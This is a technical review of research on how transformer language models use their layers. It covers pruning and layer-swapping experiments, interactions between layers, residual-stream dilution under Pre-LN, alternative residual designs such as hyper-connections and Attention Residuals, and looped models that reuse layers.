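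Csordás and colleagues cite *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, in which Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers with little effect on MMLU, although performance on maths suffered. Gromov and colleagues also fine-tuned their pruned models slightly to repair the damage. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun and colleagues tested skipping layers, reordering them and running them in parallel, and performance on most tasks again held up. According to Csordás and colleagues, maths problems such as those in GSM8K were the notable exception in all studies of this kind.

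If layers act as successive steps, removing some should make maths fail first. But a general loss of accuracy could also ruin maths scores, even if the removed layers had nothing to do with maths, because the answers are long and one wrong token can spoil them. A model that gets each token right 99 per cent of the time completes 100 tokens without an error in 37 per cent of cases. At 97 per cent per token, that falls to 5 per cent. Testing pruned models on sums with one-token answers would help separate the two explanations.

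The models that Men and colleagues pruned date from 2023, and later work shows more specifically what is redundant. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that removed attention heads, rather than layers, from Qwen3-4B, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Removing heads that put most of their attention on the special token at the start of the text left accuracy close to normal, and these heads were concentrated in the deeper layers. An induction head also attends mostly to this token when it finds no match, so a head can be idle on most tokens and still matter for a few.

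### Deleting and swapping single layers

Removing a single layer usually does little harm. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that only the first layer was crucial and that deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity. The experiment repeated one by Veit and colleagues on image networks, with the same result.

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested the effect of deleting a single layer or swapping two neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, again without retraining. The models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original accuracy in predicting the next token, except when the change involved layers at the start or end of the model. Deleting or moving the first layer made the predictions close to random in every model. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models but not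 in GPT-2.

The last layer may be special because it is part of the output stage. When Men and colleagues deleted the whole last layer of Llama 2 7B, perplexity rose from 7.6 to 13.4. Deleting only its attention block raised perplexity to 7.65, and deleting only its MLP raised it to 12.35.

In the middle of the models, swapping neighbouring layers did less harm than deleting layers. Averaging predicts this, and Lad and colleagues take it as a sign that some layers' operations can run in either order. But swapping neighbours is a weak test of whether order matters. If each step of a model's computation spans several layers, most swaps exchange two layers within the same step and leave the order of the steps intact.

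Lad and colleagues in fact propose that models work in four stages:

- In the first layers, attention goes mostly to nearby tokens and joins the fragments of a word or name. They call this detokenisation.
- Up to about the middle, the layers build features of the meaning. Linear probes could tell best from these layers whether a word such as "bank" had the same sense in two sentences, although the logit lens still showed no confident prediction.
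- From the middle on, "prediction neurons" in the MLPs each raise the probability of certain tokens. They are most common at about 85 per cent of the model's depth.
- In the last layers, "suppression neurons" lower the probability of unlikely tokens and sharpen the prediction.

The evidence for the stages mostly shows how averages change with depth. Lad and colleagues say the boundaries are approximate and several stages can occur in one layer. Csordás and colleagues object that less attention to nearby tokens doesn't necessarily mean a model has finished combining its context, since it may be attending to more distant tokens instead.

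Lad and colleagues found some support for the last stage by taking blocks of five layers and running each layer twice. Repeating layers from the second half of a model made its predictions more confident, and repeats at 80 to 90 per cent of the depth improved benchmark scores. Applying the same weights a second time could therefore help, which would be surprising if each of these layers carried out one distinct step.

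Moving a layer from one stage into another would test the proposal more directly than swapping neighbours. If the stages are real, swapping layers 8 and 24 of a 32-layer model should do far more damage than swapping layers 8 and 9.

### Following the effect of a skipped layer

Csordás and colleagues skipped single layers of Llama 3.1 70B on ten GSM8K problems. Skipping a layer in the second half changed the current prediction about as much as skipping an early layer did, but it hardly affected later tokens or the updates made by other layers in that half. Only a few layers in that half, at the very top, noticeably affected later tokens. The 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 behaved the same way.

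Late layers necessarily affect later tokens less than early layers do, because only attention carries information from one token to later ones. The last layer cannot affect later tokens at all, and layer 79 can affect them only through the attention block in layer 80. Layer 45, however, has 35 layers above it, and the architecture allows all of them to use its output. Csordás and colleagues infer that the late layers refine one prediction and compute nothing that the model will use again.

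The figures are maximums over tokens and problems, so the weak effect on later tokens is the more reliable finding. The strong effect on the current prediction could come from a few unusual tokens.

Csordás and colleagues also looked for later layers that directly use an earlier layer's output. They subtracted one layer's update from the input of a single later layer, without letting the change spread further. This had a strong effect on the later layer in only a few pairs, and the two layers were often far apart. One would expect this pattern from specific circuits such as induction heads, which can exist in a model whose layers are mostly independent.

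Qwen 3 32B was an exception. Its layers up to about the fortieth seemed to work independently of what earlier layers had computed at preceding tokens. Around that point, a single layer gathered most of the information from those tokens at once, and all the layers before it mattered. So not all deep transformers divide into an interdependent first half and an independent second half.

### What layers produce only together

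Removing a layer takes away its own update as well as its influence on others. Kim and Lim isolate the influence. For a set of layers $S$, let $F^S(h)$ be the stream that results when only the layers in $S$ run, in their usual order. The part that two layers produce only together is

$$U_{\{i,j\}} = F^{\{i,j\}} - F^{\{i\}} - F^{\{j\}} + F^{\emptyset}$$

where $F^{\emptyset}$ is the unchanged stream. Substituting the updates gives

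$$\big(h + g_i(h) + g_j(h+g_i(h))\big) - \big(h+g_i(h)\big) - \big(h+g_j(h)\big) + h = \delta_{ij}(h)$$

As an example, take a stream of three numbers that starts as (1, 0, 0). Layer $i$ copies the first number into the second place, and layer $j$ copies the second number into the third place. Together they produce (1, 1, 1). Layer $i$ on its own produces (1, 1, 0), while layer $j$ on its own finds a zero to copy and leaves (1, 0, 0). The joint part is

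$$(1,1,1) - (1,1,0) - (1,0,0) + (1,0,0) = (0,0,1)$$

The third number appears only when both layers run. If layer $j$ copied the first number instead, its output would not depend on layer $i$, and the joint part would be zero.

With three layers, the calculation also has to remove everything that pairs of layers explain:

$$U_{\{1,2,3\}} = F^{\{1,2,3\}} - F^{\{1,2\}} - F^{\{1,3\}} - F^{\{2,3\}} + F^{\{1\}} + F^{\{2\}} + F^{\{3\}} - F^{\emptyset}$$

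The same alternating signs apply to larger sets. The number of layers in a set is called its order. A set of six layers requires $2^6 = 64$ partial runs. Kim and Lim divide the size of $U$ by the size of the update that the last layer in the set actually writes. This ratio can exceed 1, so it is not a share of that update.

They computed this for all sets of two to six neighbouring layers in seven models, at the start and end of training. If a model had no untrained version available, they used the earliest one the developers had released. The table gives averages for three of the five orders.

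| Model | Layers | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 0.43 → 0.69 | 0.21 → 0.66 | 0.06 → 1.38 |
| OLMo-1B | 16 | 0.39 → 0.80 | 0.19 → 0.74 | 0.07 → 1.08 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 0.35 → 0.62 | 0.14 → 0.54 | 0.02 → 0.98 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 0.35 → 0.58 | 0.14 → 0.52 | 0.02 → 1.23 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 0.30 → 0.55 | 0.11 → 0.48 | 0.02 → 0.81 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 0.30 → 0.54 | 0.11 → 0.54 | 0.02 → 1.40 |
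| Amber-7B | 32 | 0.30 → 0.52 | 0.12 → 0.36 | 0.03 → 0.37 |

The joint part grew in all 35 combinations of model and order, by factors of 1.6 to 64. In Pythia-1.4B the growth began only after about 2 billion training tokens. If training only taught each layer to make its own correction, there would be no reason for this growth. But the measure does not adjust for the size of the earlier layers' updates. If those updates become larger during training, later layers will react more strongly even without learning to use the information in them.

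The table also suggests that neighbouring layers depend on each other less in deeper models, as they would if each layer took a smaller step. Kim and Lim do not discuss this. At order 2, the final values are 0.69 and 0.80 in the models with 16 layers, about 0.6 in those with 24 and 0.52 to 0.55 in those with 32. But the values at the start of training fall with depth in much the same proportion, so the pattern may come from the architecture rather than from anything the models learned.

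To test whether the joint part affects predictions, Kim and Lim subtracted it from the stream just after the last layer of the set and let the remaining layers run normally. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same size. The table shows the factor by which perplexity rose.

| Model and vector removed | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Order 5 | Order 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, joint part | 6.6 | 809 | 63 | 1,472 | 1,253 |
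| Pythia-6.9B, random | 3.0 | 2.0 | 5.4 | 162 | 898 |
| Amber-7B, joint part | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Amber-7B, random | 1.20 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.09 | 1.20 |

Removing the joint part did more damage in all 35 cases. At order 3, it raised Pythia-6.9B's perplexity from 19.3 to about 15,600, so the model no longer worked. The differences were much smaller in Amber-7B, which has the same number of layers and the same width, so such large differences are not typical of models of this size.

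Random vectors are a lenient control. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction mostly misses the directions that the model uses, so removing almost any real part of a layer's update would probably do more harm. A stricter control would remove an equally large piece of the update that the last layer makes without the other layers. The experiment shows that the joint part matters for predictions, but not that it matters more than what the layers contribute separately.

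At order 2, removing the joint part is the same as running two layers side by side, which harmed models fairly little in other studies. The factor of 6.6 may therefore come largely from the first few layers, where any disturbance does severe damage. Kim and Lim's removal of whole blocks supports this. Perplexity rose to 8,146 when they removed layers 3 to 6 of Pythia-6.9B, the block with the strongest joint computation, but only to 39.7 when they removed layers 22 to 25, where it was weakest.

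Even the mildest removals raised the loss substantially. Kim and Lim selected pairs of layers as safe to remove from Pythia-6.9B, but removing the better pair still raised perplexity from 19.3 to 32.4, an increase in loss of 0.52 nats. By comparison, going from one layer to 24 in Petty and colleagues' largest matched models lowered the loss by 0.69 nats. The two results come from different texts, but the comparison shows that a model can be called "robust" to losing two of its 32 layers and still predict text much less well without them.

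Kim and Lim do not claim that joint computation causes the better performance. It might let a model express more complex functions, or it might be a by-product of learning to solve problems that need several steps. They suggest testing this by varying how many steps the training task requires, or by tracking whether joint computation appears before or after a particular ability. They measured only neighbouring layers, so they would miss circuits like the pairs of distant layers that Csordás and colleagues found.

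### Why harmless removals can mislead

When a model still works well after a layer is removed, the remaining layers may have compensated for it. *The Hydra Effect* describes cases in which removing one attention layer caused another to take over part of its function. Suppose a layer normally adds 2 points to the score of the right token, and later layers add 1.5 points more than usual when that layer is missing. Removing the layer lowers the score by only 0.5, so the layer seems a quarter as important as it is in a normal run.

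Such self-repair is easy to confuse with redundancy, and Lad and colleagues mention both as possible reasons for the robustness of the middle layers. The two have opposite implications for depth, because redundant layers do the same thing whether or not the others are present, while compensating layers change their updates in response to what is missing and so depend on the other layers. One can tell them apart by removing a layer while holding the later layers' updates at their normal values. If the prediction gets much worse than when those updates are free to change, the later layers had been compensating.

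Skipping a layer can also exaggerate its importance, because later layers receive unfamiliar inputs. Lad and colleagues explain the failure without a first layer this way, regarding that layer as an extension of the embedding that puts each token into a form the rest of the model can read. Kim and Lim's measure has a similar problem. Most of the 64 partial runs at order 6 leave out several layers, so some of the joint part may reflect how later layers react to unnatural inputs. Briefly retraining the model after a removal helps separate the effect of unfamiliar inputs from the loss of an essential step, because damage that disappears quickly was probably due to the inputs.

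A different problem affects studies that call layers redundant because the stream looks much the same before and after them. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, show that streams look alike even when every layer adds something entirely new. They compare layers with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is close to 1 when two layers agree on which texts are similar to each other, and 0 when their vectors are unrelated. Their effective depth is equivalent to one divided by the average similarity over all pairs of layers, including each layer paired with itself:

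$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{m=1}^{L}\text{CKA}(h_l,h_m)}$$

If all layers held unrelated vectors, this would equal $L$, and if all held the same vector, it would equal 1. Now suppose that each layer adds an update of the same size that is unrelated to all the others. After layer $m$ the stream contains $m$ updates, of which the first $l$ were already there after layer $l$. The similarity of the two streams is then $l/m$. For a given $m$, the similarities with all earlier layers add up to $(m-1)/2$, so the double sum comes to $L(L+1)/2$, and

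$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{2L}{L+1}$$

This value is 1.94 for 32 layers and 1.98 for 80, and it never reaches 2. A value near 2 therefore does not mean the model uses only two of its layers.

Fifteen of the 16 language models had values below this reference, mostly by 20 to 44 per cent. The exception, Gemma-3-12B, also fell below it once Gahtan and colleagues corrected for unusually large vectors at the first token. They attribute most of the gap to similarity between the layers' updates. This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that neighbouring updates are nearly perpendicular, but both can be true because CKA ignores rotation, so it counts two layers as similar if they write the same information in different directions. Together, the findings would fit layers that repeat information without repeating the same vector.

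Block Influence has the same weakness as other comparisons of accumulated states. If all updates were equally large and unrelated, the second layer would score 0.29 and the thirty-second only 0.016, because the same addition turns a long vector less than a short one. Men and colleagues found that removing low-scoring layers tends to hurt performance less, so the score is useful for pruning, but a low score cannot show that a late layer repeats the work of earlier ones.

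## How training and residual connections limit the use of later layers

The growing length of the residual stream makes late layers look unimportant, and it may actually make them less effective. On this account, the gains from depth shrink because of how developers build and train transformers, and a better design would get more out of the same number of layers. The most thorough comparison of designs supports this for two of the ten it covers. The differences are only a few hundredths of a nat, so the standard design probably wastes only a small part of the possible gains from depth.

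### A growing residual stream

In a Pre-LN model, each block normalises its input, so a longer stream does not make the block's output any larger. Suppose that every layer adds an update of length 1 and that the updates are perpendicular to one another. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) uses nearly the same assumption to show how the stream $h$ grows. The squared lengths add up, so after $\ell$ updates

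$$\lVert h\rVert = \sqrt{\ell}, \qquad \frac{\text{length of the next update}}{\lVert h\rVert} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\ell}}$$

After 4 updates the stream has a length of 2, and the next update turns it by 27 degrees. After 64 updates it has a length of 8, and the next one turns it by only 7 degrees.

The same arithmetic applies to a late layer's input. Normalisation divides the residual stream vector by its length, so the layer after the first 64 receives each earlier layer's output at an eighth of its original size. Researchers call this Pre-LN dilution. It weakens a late layer's effect on the prediction and makes it harder for later layers to build on any one earlier layer's output.

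Training can compensate by making later updates larger. Layer $\ell$ has to add a vector about $\sqrt{\ell}$ long to change the stream as much as the first layers did, and *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* describes such growing outputs in real models. This seems to happen in Pythia-410m, where each of the 22 middle layers turned the stream by about 26 degrees. If those updates were perpendicular to the stream, each was about half as long as the stream, and the stream became roughly ten times longer over the 22 layers. A growing stream therefore does not necessarily mean that late layers have little effect, but the early layers' outputs still end up as a small fraction of the total.

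Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, argue that Pre-LN is the main reason late layers do so little. They look at how a block's output responds to a small change in the stream:

$$\frac{\partial h_{\ell+1}}{\partial h_\ell} = I + \frac{\partial F_\ell}{\partial\,\text{Norm}(h_\ell)}\cdot\frac{\partial\,\text{Norm}(h_\ell)}{\partial h_\ell}$$

Here $F_\ell$ is the block, and $I$ represents the stream passing through unchanged. Normalisation divides by the stream's typical size $\sigma_\ell$, so the second term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sigma_\ell$ unless the weights grow. If $\sigma_\ell^2$ grows exponentially, these terms have a finite sum, and very late layers pass the stream along almost unchanged.

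The theorem bounds the growth of $\sigma_\ell^2$ between linear and exponential, so it does not show that the growth is exponential. It also assumes independent random weights, which describe an untrained model better than a trained one. The formula behind the theorem multiplies $\sigma_\ell^2$ by about $1 + 1/\sigma_\ell$ at each layer, which makes it grow in proportion to $\ell^2$. A layer's response would then fall as $1/\ell$, but the sum of these responses over layers has no upper limit, so the late layers together could still change the stream a great deal.

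The experiments are more persuasive. Sun and colleagues trained two models with 130 million parameters that differed only in normalisation. One used Pre-LN and the other Post-LN, an older design that normalises the residual stream after each addition and so stops it from growing. In the Pre-LN model, removing most layers after the first hardly affected accuracy on a multiple-choice science test. In the Post-LN model, removing early layers had little effect, while removing deep layers did more harm. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reports that making Pre-LN models deeper at a fixed width increased the stream's variance after the last layer and that the deeper models used their layers less effectively.

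### LayerNorm Scaling

Sun and colleagues propose a simple remedy, LayerNorm Scaling (LNS), which divides each block's normalised input by the square root of the layer number:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell\!\left(\frac{\text{Norm}(h_\ell)}{\sqrt{\ell}}\right)$$

Smaller inputs produce smaller updates, so the stream grows more slowly. If layer $\ell$ now adds a vector of length $1/\sqrt{\ell}$, the squared length after 64 layers is

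$$1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1{64} \approx 4.7$$

The stream is then about 2.2 long instead of 8, but the 64th update is only an eighth as long as before, so it falls from 12.5 per cent of the stream's length to about 6 per cent. With updates of this size, LNS reduces the late layer's relative effect. It can help only if the stream would otherwise grow much faster, or if the scaling leads later layers to learn larger weights.

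Sun and colleagues report that LNS lowered the loss in models of 130 million to 7 billion parameters. Later tests are less favourable. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 400 billion tokens and got a loss of 1.97 with LNS and 1.96 without it. The LNS model's predictions also settled in earlier layers than the standard model's, which is the opposite of what the method is meant to achieve.

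### Unequal gradients

Ahmad, Cao and Yun (2026), in *CascadeFormer*, offer a rival explanation based on the gradients that train each layer. A gradient tells the optimiser how to change a weight to reduce the loss. In a residual network with $N$ layers, the gradient at the input to layer $\ell$ is

$$g_\ell = g_{\text{final}} + \sum_{k=\ell}^{N-1} J_k^{\top} g_{k+1}$$

where $J_k$ describes how layer $k$ responds to its input. An early layer receives a contribution from every layer above it, but the last layer has none above it. Counting the direct path and the output stage too, Ahmad and colleagues give layer $\ell$ a "fan-in" of $N - \ell + 2$. In an eight-layer model, this runs from 9 for the first layer to 2 for the last. They argue that late layers learn less because their gradients combine fewer kinds of information, whatever the gradients' size.

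In a 16-layer model with about 1.2 billion parameters, removing layers that had larger gradients during training tended to reduce performance more (a rank correlation of 0.62). Two experiments tried to separate the effect of the gradients' size from that of their number of sources. Rescaling the gradients to the same size in every layer made late layers less important. This is weak evidence against size as the cause, because the optimiser, AdamW, already divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size.

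In the other experiment, an eight-layer model ran its last four layers two, three, three and five times, respectively, reusing the same weights each time. Their fan-in rose from 5, 4, 3 and 2 to 27, 33, 24 and 20, and they became more important than the first four layers. But a layer that runs five times also does more of the model's computation, so removing it should do more damage regardless of the gradients it received.

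Ahmad and colleagues also used their account to build models with fewer attention heads in later layers. The best of these matched the perplexity of a uniform 15-layer model, and its inference was 8.6 per cent faster. They did not test a model with narrower early layers, which would have shown whether it matters which layers are narrower.

At around 16 layers, training a model with one more layer lowers the loss very little. Among the uniform baselines, a model trained with 15 layers had a loss only about 0.01 nats higher than one trained with 16, whereas removing a layer from a trained 16-layer model raised its loss by about 0.10 nats.

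### Changing how layers read earlier results

LNS keeps a single residual stream and adds every update to it with the same weight. In two newer designs, the model learns how to combine the outputs of earlier layers.

Hyper-connections (HC) keep several residual streams, usually four. If the rows of $X_\ell$ are the streams at one token, a block updates them as follows:

$$X_{\ell+1} = A_\ell X_\ell + b_\ell\, F_\ell\big(\text{Norm}(c_\ell X_\ell)\big)$$

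The weights $c_\ell$ combine the streams into one input for the block, $b_\ell$ sets how much of the output goes to each stream, and the matrix $A_\ell$ mixes the streams with one another. Each has a part that is fixed after training and a part that depends on the current text. For example, an early layer could write a result to the third stream, the next ten layers could leave that stream mostly alone, and a later layer could then read the result without dilution. In preliminary experiments for *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that HC lowered the loss by 0.027 nats and that mixing the streams accounted for 0.022 nats of this.

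The mixing can also make training unstable. A signal that passes through many layers is multiplied by each layer's matrix $A_\ell$, and nothing limits the size of the product of these matrices. In a model with 27 billion parameters, Xie and colleagues found that the product could amplify signals up to 3,000 times. The loss jumped after about 12,000 training steps.

Manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC) allow only mixing matrices with no negative entries whose rows and columns each add up to 1. The Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm produces such matrices by rescaling the rows and columns in turn. Each stream then becomes a weighted average of the old streams, so mixing cannot amplify them. With four streams, mHC increased training time by 6.7 per cent.

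Attention Residuals (AttnRes), which Moonshot's Kimi team introduced in 2026, replace the running sum altogether. Each block gets its input by attending over the outputs of earlier blocks at the same token. *Depth Memory* (2026) writes the rule in essentially this form:

$$h_\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{\ell-1}\alpha_{\ell i}\,v_i, \qquad \alpha_{\ell i} = \frac{\exp\!\big(w_\ell\cdot\text{Norm}(v_i)\big)}{\sum_{j=0}^{\ell-1}\exp\!\big(w_\ell\cdot\text{Norm}(v_j)\big)}$$

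Here $v_0$ is the token's embedding, $v_i$ is the output of block $i$, and $w_\ell$ is a vector the model learns for block $\ell$. The weights sum to 1, so a block's input does not keep growing with depth, and a block can take nearly all of its input from one earlier result. *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026) notes that this is restrictive because the same vector $v_i$ determines both how much weight a result gets and what the block receives from it.

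Full AttnRes has to keep every earlier output in memory. Block AttnRes saves memory by dividing the layers into groups and storing only the sum of each completed group's outputs and the running sum for the current group.

### Ten designs at equal size

*DEPTHBENCH* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these designs make extra layers more useful. They trained ten designs with about 400 million parameters on 8 billion tokens each. The shapes ranged from 16 layers of width 1,216 to 32 layers of width 896, and three of the designs went up to 70 layers of width 640. They tried four learning rates for each design. The best rate was the same for every shape within a design, so a poor choice of rate is unlikely to explain the results.

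| Design | Change from the standard layer | Loss from 16 to 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | None | Rises from 2.759 to 2.782 |
| Sandwich-LN | Also normalises each block's output | Weak or uneven trend |
| LNS | Divides the normalised input by √ℓ | Weak or uneven trend |
| DeepNorm and KEEL | Enlarge the stream before adding the update, then normalise the sum | Weak or uneven trend |
| MoDA | Attention also reads keys and values from earlier layers | Weak or uneven trend |
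| HC | Several streams with free mixing | Falls from 2.729 to 2.699 |
| mHC | Several streams with constrained mixing | Lowest at 24 layers |
| Full AttnRes | Attends over all earlier outputs | Falls from 2.751 to 2.718 |
| Block AttnRes | Attends over sums of earlier outputs | Lowest at 20 layers (2.715), then 2.730 at 32 |

HC and Full AttnRes kept improving up to 70 layers. They also tended to improve with depth on coding, science and maths texts. The other designs did not consistently benefit from being deeper and narrower.

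Narrower models have smaller embedding matrices, so the number of parameters inside the layers rose from 284 million at 16 layers to 309 million at 32. The scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues predicts that this increase alone would lower the loss by almost 0.02 nats, more than half of HC's gain. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a second series with about 300 million parameters inside the layers at every depth. HC and Full AttnRes still improved with depth, even though the deeper models had fewer parameters in total. Pre-LN's loss rose in the first series despite the extra parameters in its layers, so correcting for them makes its result look worse.

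The better designs also help without any extra depth. At 16 layers, HC's loss was 0.030 nats lower than Pre-LN's. Going to 32 layers lowered HC's loss by another 0.030 nats but raised Pre-LN's by 0.023. Block AttnRes with 20 layers did slightly better than Full AttnRes with 32, so a design that improves steadily with depth is not necessarily the best choice at a given size.

These differences are small compared with the 0.69-nat difference between one layer and 24 in Petty and colleagues' largest models, which had a similar number of parameters. Pre-LN does not prevent that larger gain, but dilution can help explain why adding layers stops helping at around 20 layers in models of this size.

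The depth at which added layers stop helping depends on what else changes with depth. *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes a test of models with up to 512 layers, with the learning rate tuned for each method at each depth. Pre-LN kept improving up to 256 layers and then got worse, while LNS got worse after 96. Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, report that their design KEEL trained reliably with more than 1,000 layers and did better than Pre-LN at every depth from 64 layers up. Yet KEEL gained little from depth in the comparison at equal size, so a design can train reliably at great depth without benefiting much when parameters move from width to depth.

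### Larger models and the cost of depth

Wang and colleagues also trained models with 1.6 billion parameters and 28, 40 or 54 layers. Full AttnRes still improved with depth, but HC no longer showed a clear gain. This is a weak test of HC, because they used one untuned learning rate for all of these models and HC is especially sensitive to the learning rate. One of their HC models with 500 million parameters had already failed because its gradients exploded.

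Depth-aware training rules should make such comparisons fairer. Dey and colleagues proposed one such method, CompleteP, in 2025. As Kapl and colleagues describe it, CompleteP adjusts training for depth and width so that settings tuned at one depth also work at another.

Deeper models also need more computation, memory and GPU time to run at the same parameter count. Going from 16 to 70 layers raised the computation needed to read 4,096 tokens from about 3.0 to 4.4 trillion operations and more than doubled the memory that attention needs for past tokens. GPU time rose more steeply than the number of operations because a narrow model has smaller matrix multiplications and has to do more of them in sequence. Full AttnRes used the most memory and HC the most GPU time. Some of the gain from depth would shrink or disappear if the models being compared used equal computing resources to run.

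Developers of large models have chosen the less resource-intensive or more stable versions. *Efficient and provably convergent end-to-end training of deep neural networks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 uses mHC. Wang and colleagues took their setting of about eight groups for Block AttnRes from the original AttnRes report and the report on Kimi K3. These are the two versions whose advantage did not keep growing with depth in their own tests, so their adoption is not evidence that large models now benefit from many more layers.

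In mHC, the cause may be the averaging that keeps training stable. Suppose that two streams exchange a tenth of their content at each block:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}0.9 & 0.1\\ 0.1 & 0.9\end{pmatrix}$$

Each multiplication reduces the difference between the two streams to 80 per cent of its previous size, so about 1 per cent is left after 20 blocks. By then, anything that an early layer stored in only one stream is spread almost evenly over both. Wang and colleagues measured the effective number of independent directions that survived the mixing across the whole model. With four streams, it was 1.4 to 1.7 in mHC and 2.5 to 2.8 in HC.

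Block AttnRes has a different problem. Until the model had saved its first group sum, its layers gave almost no weight to the current running sum and kept reading the original embedding, so they were in effect working in parallel. Wang and colleagues say this stretch lasted for 2 of 16 layers, 5 of 24 and 8 of 32. The last figure is puzzling, because a 32-layer model with eight groups should save its first sum after 4 layers. Even if the correct figure is 4, some of the added layers did not add sequential steps.

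### Whether layers depend on each other more

Wang and colleagues skipped and swapped layers in the 32-layer versions to see how the models used their layers. They counted how often skipping one layer changed a later layer's update by more than 0.45 on Csordás and colleagues' measure, and how often swapping two layers changed the loss by more than 15 per cent. Both counts exclude the first quarter of the layers, which matter in almost every design.

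| Design | Skipping strongly changes a later layer | Swapping strongly changes the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | about 1% of pairs | about 8% of pairs |
| HC | about 7% | about 35% |
| Full AttnRes | about 16% | about 46% |

In the two designs that gained from depth, layers also depended more on one another, as one would expect if they composed more steps. But a model can be easy to disrupt without computing anything more useful. Removing single layers gave less clear results. HC behaved much like Pre-LN, losing most of its accuracy only when the first layer was removed.

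The tests also don't show what the additional layers compute. An HC model might carry out longer chains of steps, or it might average more varied estimates because its layers receive different inputs. Dilution and unequal gradients could limit either kind of computation. Training the same designs on tasks with a known number of steps, such as *k*-hop lookup, would help distinguish these two possibilities.

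### Growing a model during training

Developers can also change how a model uses its layers without changing the architecture. Kapl and colleagues studied two methods that start training with a few layers and repeatedly insert four more in the middle. The new layers begin as copies and then train separately. MIDAS copies the middle group of four, and LIDAS copies the four layers around the exact midpoint. Both methods produce an ordinary Pre-LN model. Training was about 29 per cent faster because the model had fewer layers for part of it.

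Later layers contributed more in the grown models. On a task that asks for the value of a variable, the conventionally trained model was close to its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models improved until the last layer. The table compares models with 1.7 billion parameters. It gives percentage scores on short maths word problems and on artificial reasoning tasks, labelled "primitives".

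| Training method | Loss | Maths | Primitives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 1.96 | 13.8 | 34.8 |
| Conventional, with LNS | 1.97 | 11.0 | 44.4 |
| MIDAS | 1.97 | 16.1 | 40.9 |
| LIDAS | 1.96 | 18.6 | 47.3 |

Kapl and colleagues attribute the better reasoning scores to greater use of depth. The scores on reasoning primitives are poor evidence for this, because LNS improved them almost as much as LIDAS without increasing the model's use of later layers. The maths scores fit this explanation better, although LIDAS's lead fell from 4.8 points to 1.3 after further training on mathematical text.

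The grown models' performance also fell less when the researchers swapped whole groups of layers. In the comparison of ten designs, however, the models that used depth better were the most sensitive to layer order, so that sensitivity can't be a general sign of useful depth. Although the grown models used their later layers more, their overall prediction loss was no lower than the conventional model's. A conventional model whose last layers seem to contribute almost nothing may therefore predict ordinary text nearly as well as it would if it used them more.

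## More parameters or more steps: evidence from models that reuse layers

An extra layer in an ordinary transformer adds both parameters and a step of computation, so its benefit could come from either. Looped models separate the two by running the same block of layers several times in a row, so that each extra pass adds steps but no parameters. In the most direct comparison, extra passes alone gave between a third and a half of the loss reduction that distinct layers gave, and a larger share of the gains on maths and look-up tasks. Several groups conclude that steps mainly help reasoning and parameters mainly help recall. The evidence supports this as a tendency, though some results do not fit.

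### Three models to compare

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, compared three kinds of model with the same width. A short model runs $k$ layers once, a looped model runs the same $k$ layers $L$ times, and a full stack runs $kL$ distinct layers once. The looped model has the short model's parameters and the full stack's number of steps. If loss$(k,L)$ is the loss of $k$ distinct layers run $L$ times, the full stack's advantage over the short model splits into two parts:

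$$\text{loss}(k,1)-\text{loss}(kL,1)=\underbrace{\text{loss}(k,1)-\text{loss}(k,L)}_{\text{more steps, same parameters}}+\underbrace{\text{loss}(k,L)-\text{loss}(kL,1)}_{\text{more parameters, same steps}}$$

The last part, the gain from distinct weights, reflects more than the value of storing more facts. Distinct weights also let layer 20 do something different from layer 4, whereas a looped model has to repeat one operation. If a prediction needs four different operations in order, much of the benefit of having different layers appears in the split as a gain from parameters.

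A full stack can copy a looped model exactly by giving every block the same weights. So when a looped model does better, the full stack has failed to learn something it could represent.

### Tasks that repeat one operation

Saunshi and colleagues first trained small models on three synthetic tasks: adding 32 three-digit numbers without writing intermediate sums, the *k*-hop task with 32 hops, and a symbolic version of Ye and colleagues' maths problems. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

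| Task | One layer, one pass | One layer, looped | Full stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 32 numbers | 0.0 | 99.6 (12 passes) | 100.0 (12 layers) |
| 32 hops | 49.0 | 99.5 (6 passes) | 99.6 (6 layers) |
| Maths problems | 24.5 | 73.2 (8 passes) | 73.2 (8 layers) |

One layer's weights were enough for all three tasks if the model could apply the layer repeatedly. On the maths problems, accuracy rose to 52.3 per cent with two passes and 69.9 per cent with four. The model achieved the 32-hop result in six steps, one fewer than the pointer-doubling construction uses.

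These tasks suit loops unusually well because applying a single rule repeatedly is enough to solve each one. Predicting ordinary text requires a much wider range of operations.

### Loss and benchmarks in language models

Saunshi and colleagues trained a 24-layer language model with about 1 billion parameters on 250 billion tokens, along with shorter and looped versions. Closed-book questions ask for facts, while open-book questions come with a passage that contains the answer. The "primitives" are mostly chains of variable assignments, such as a = 1, b = a, b = ?.

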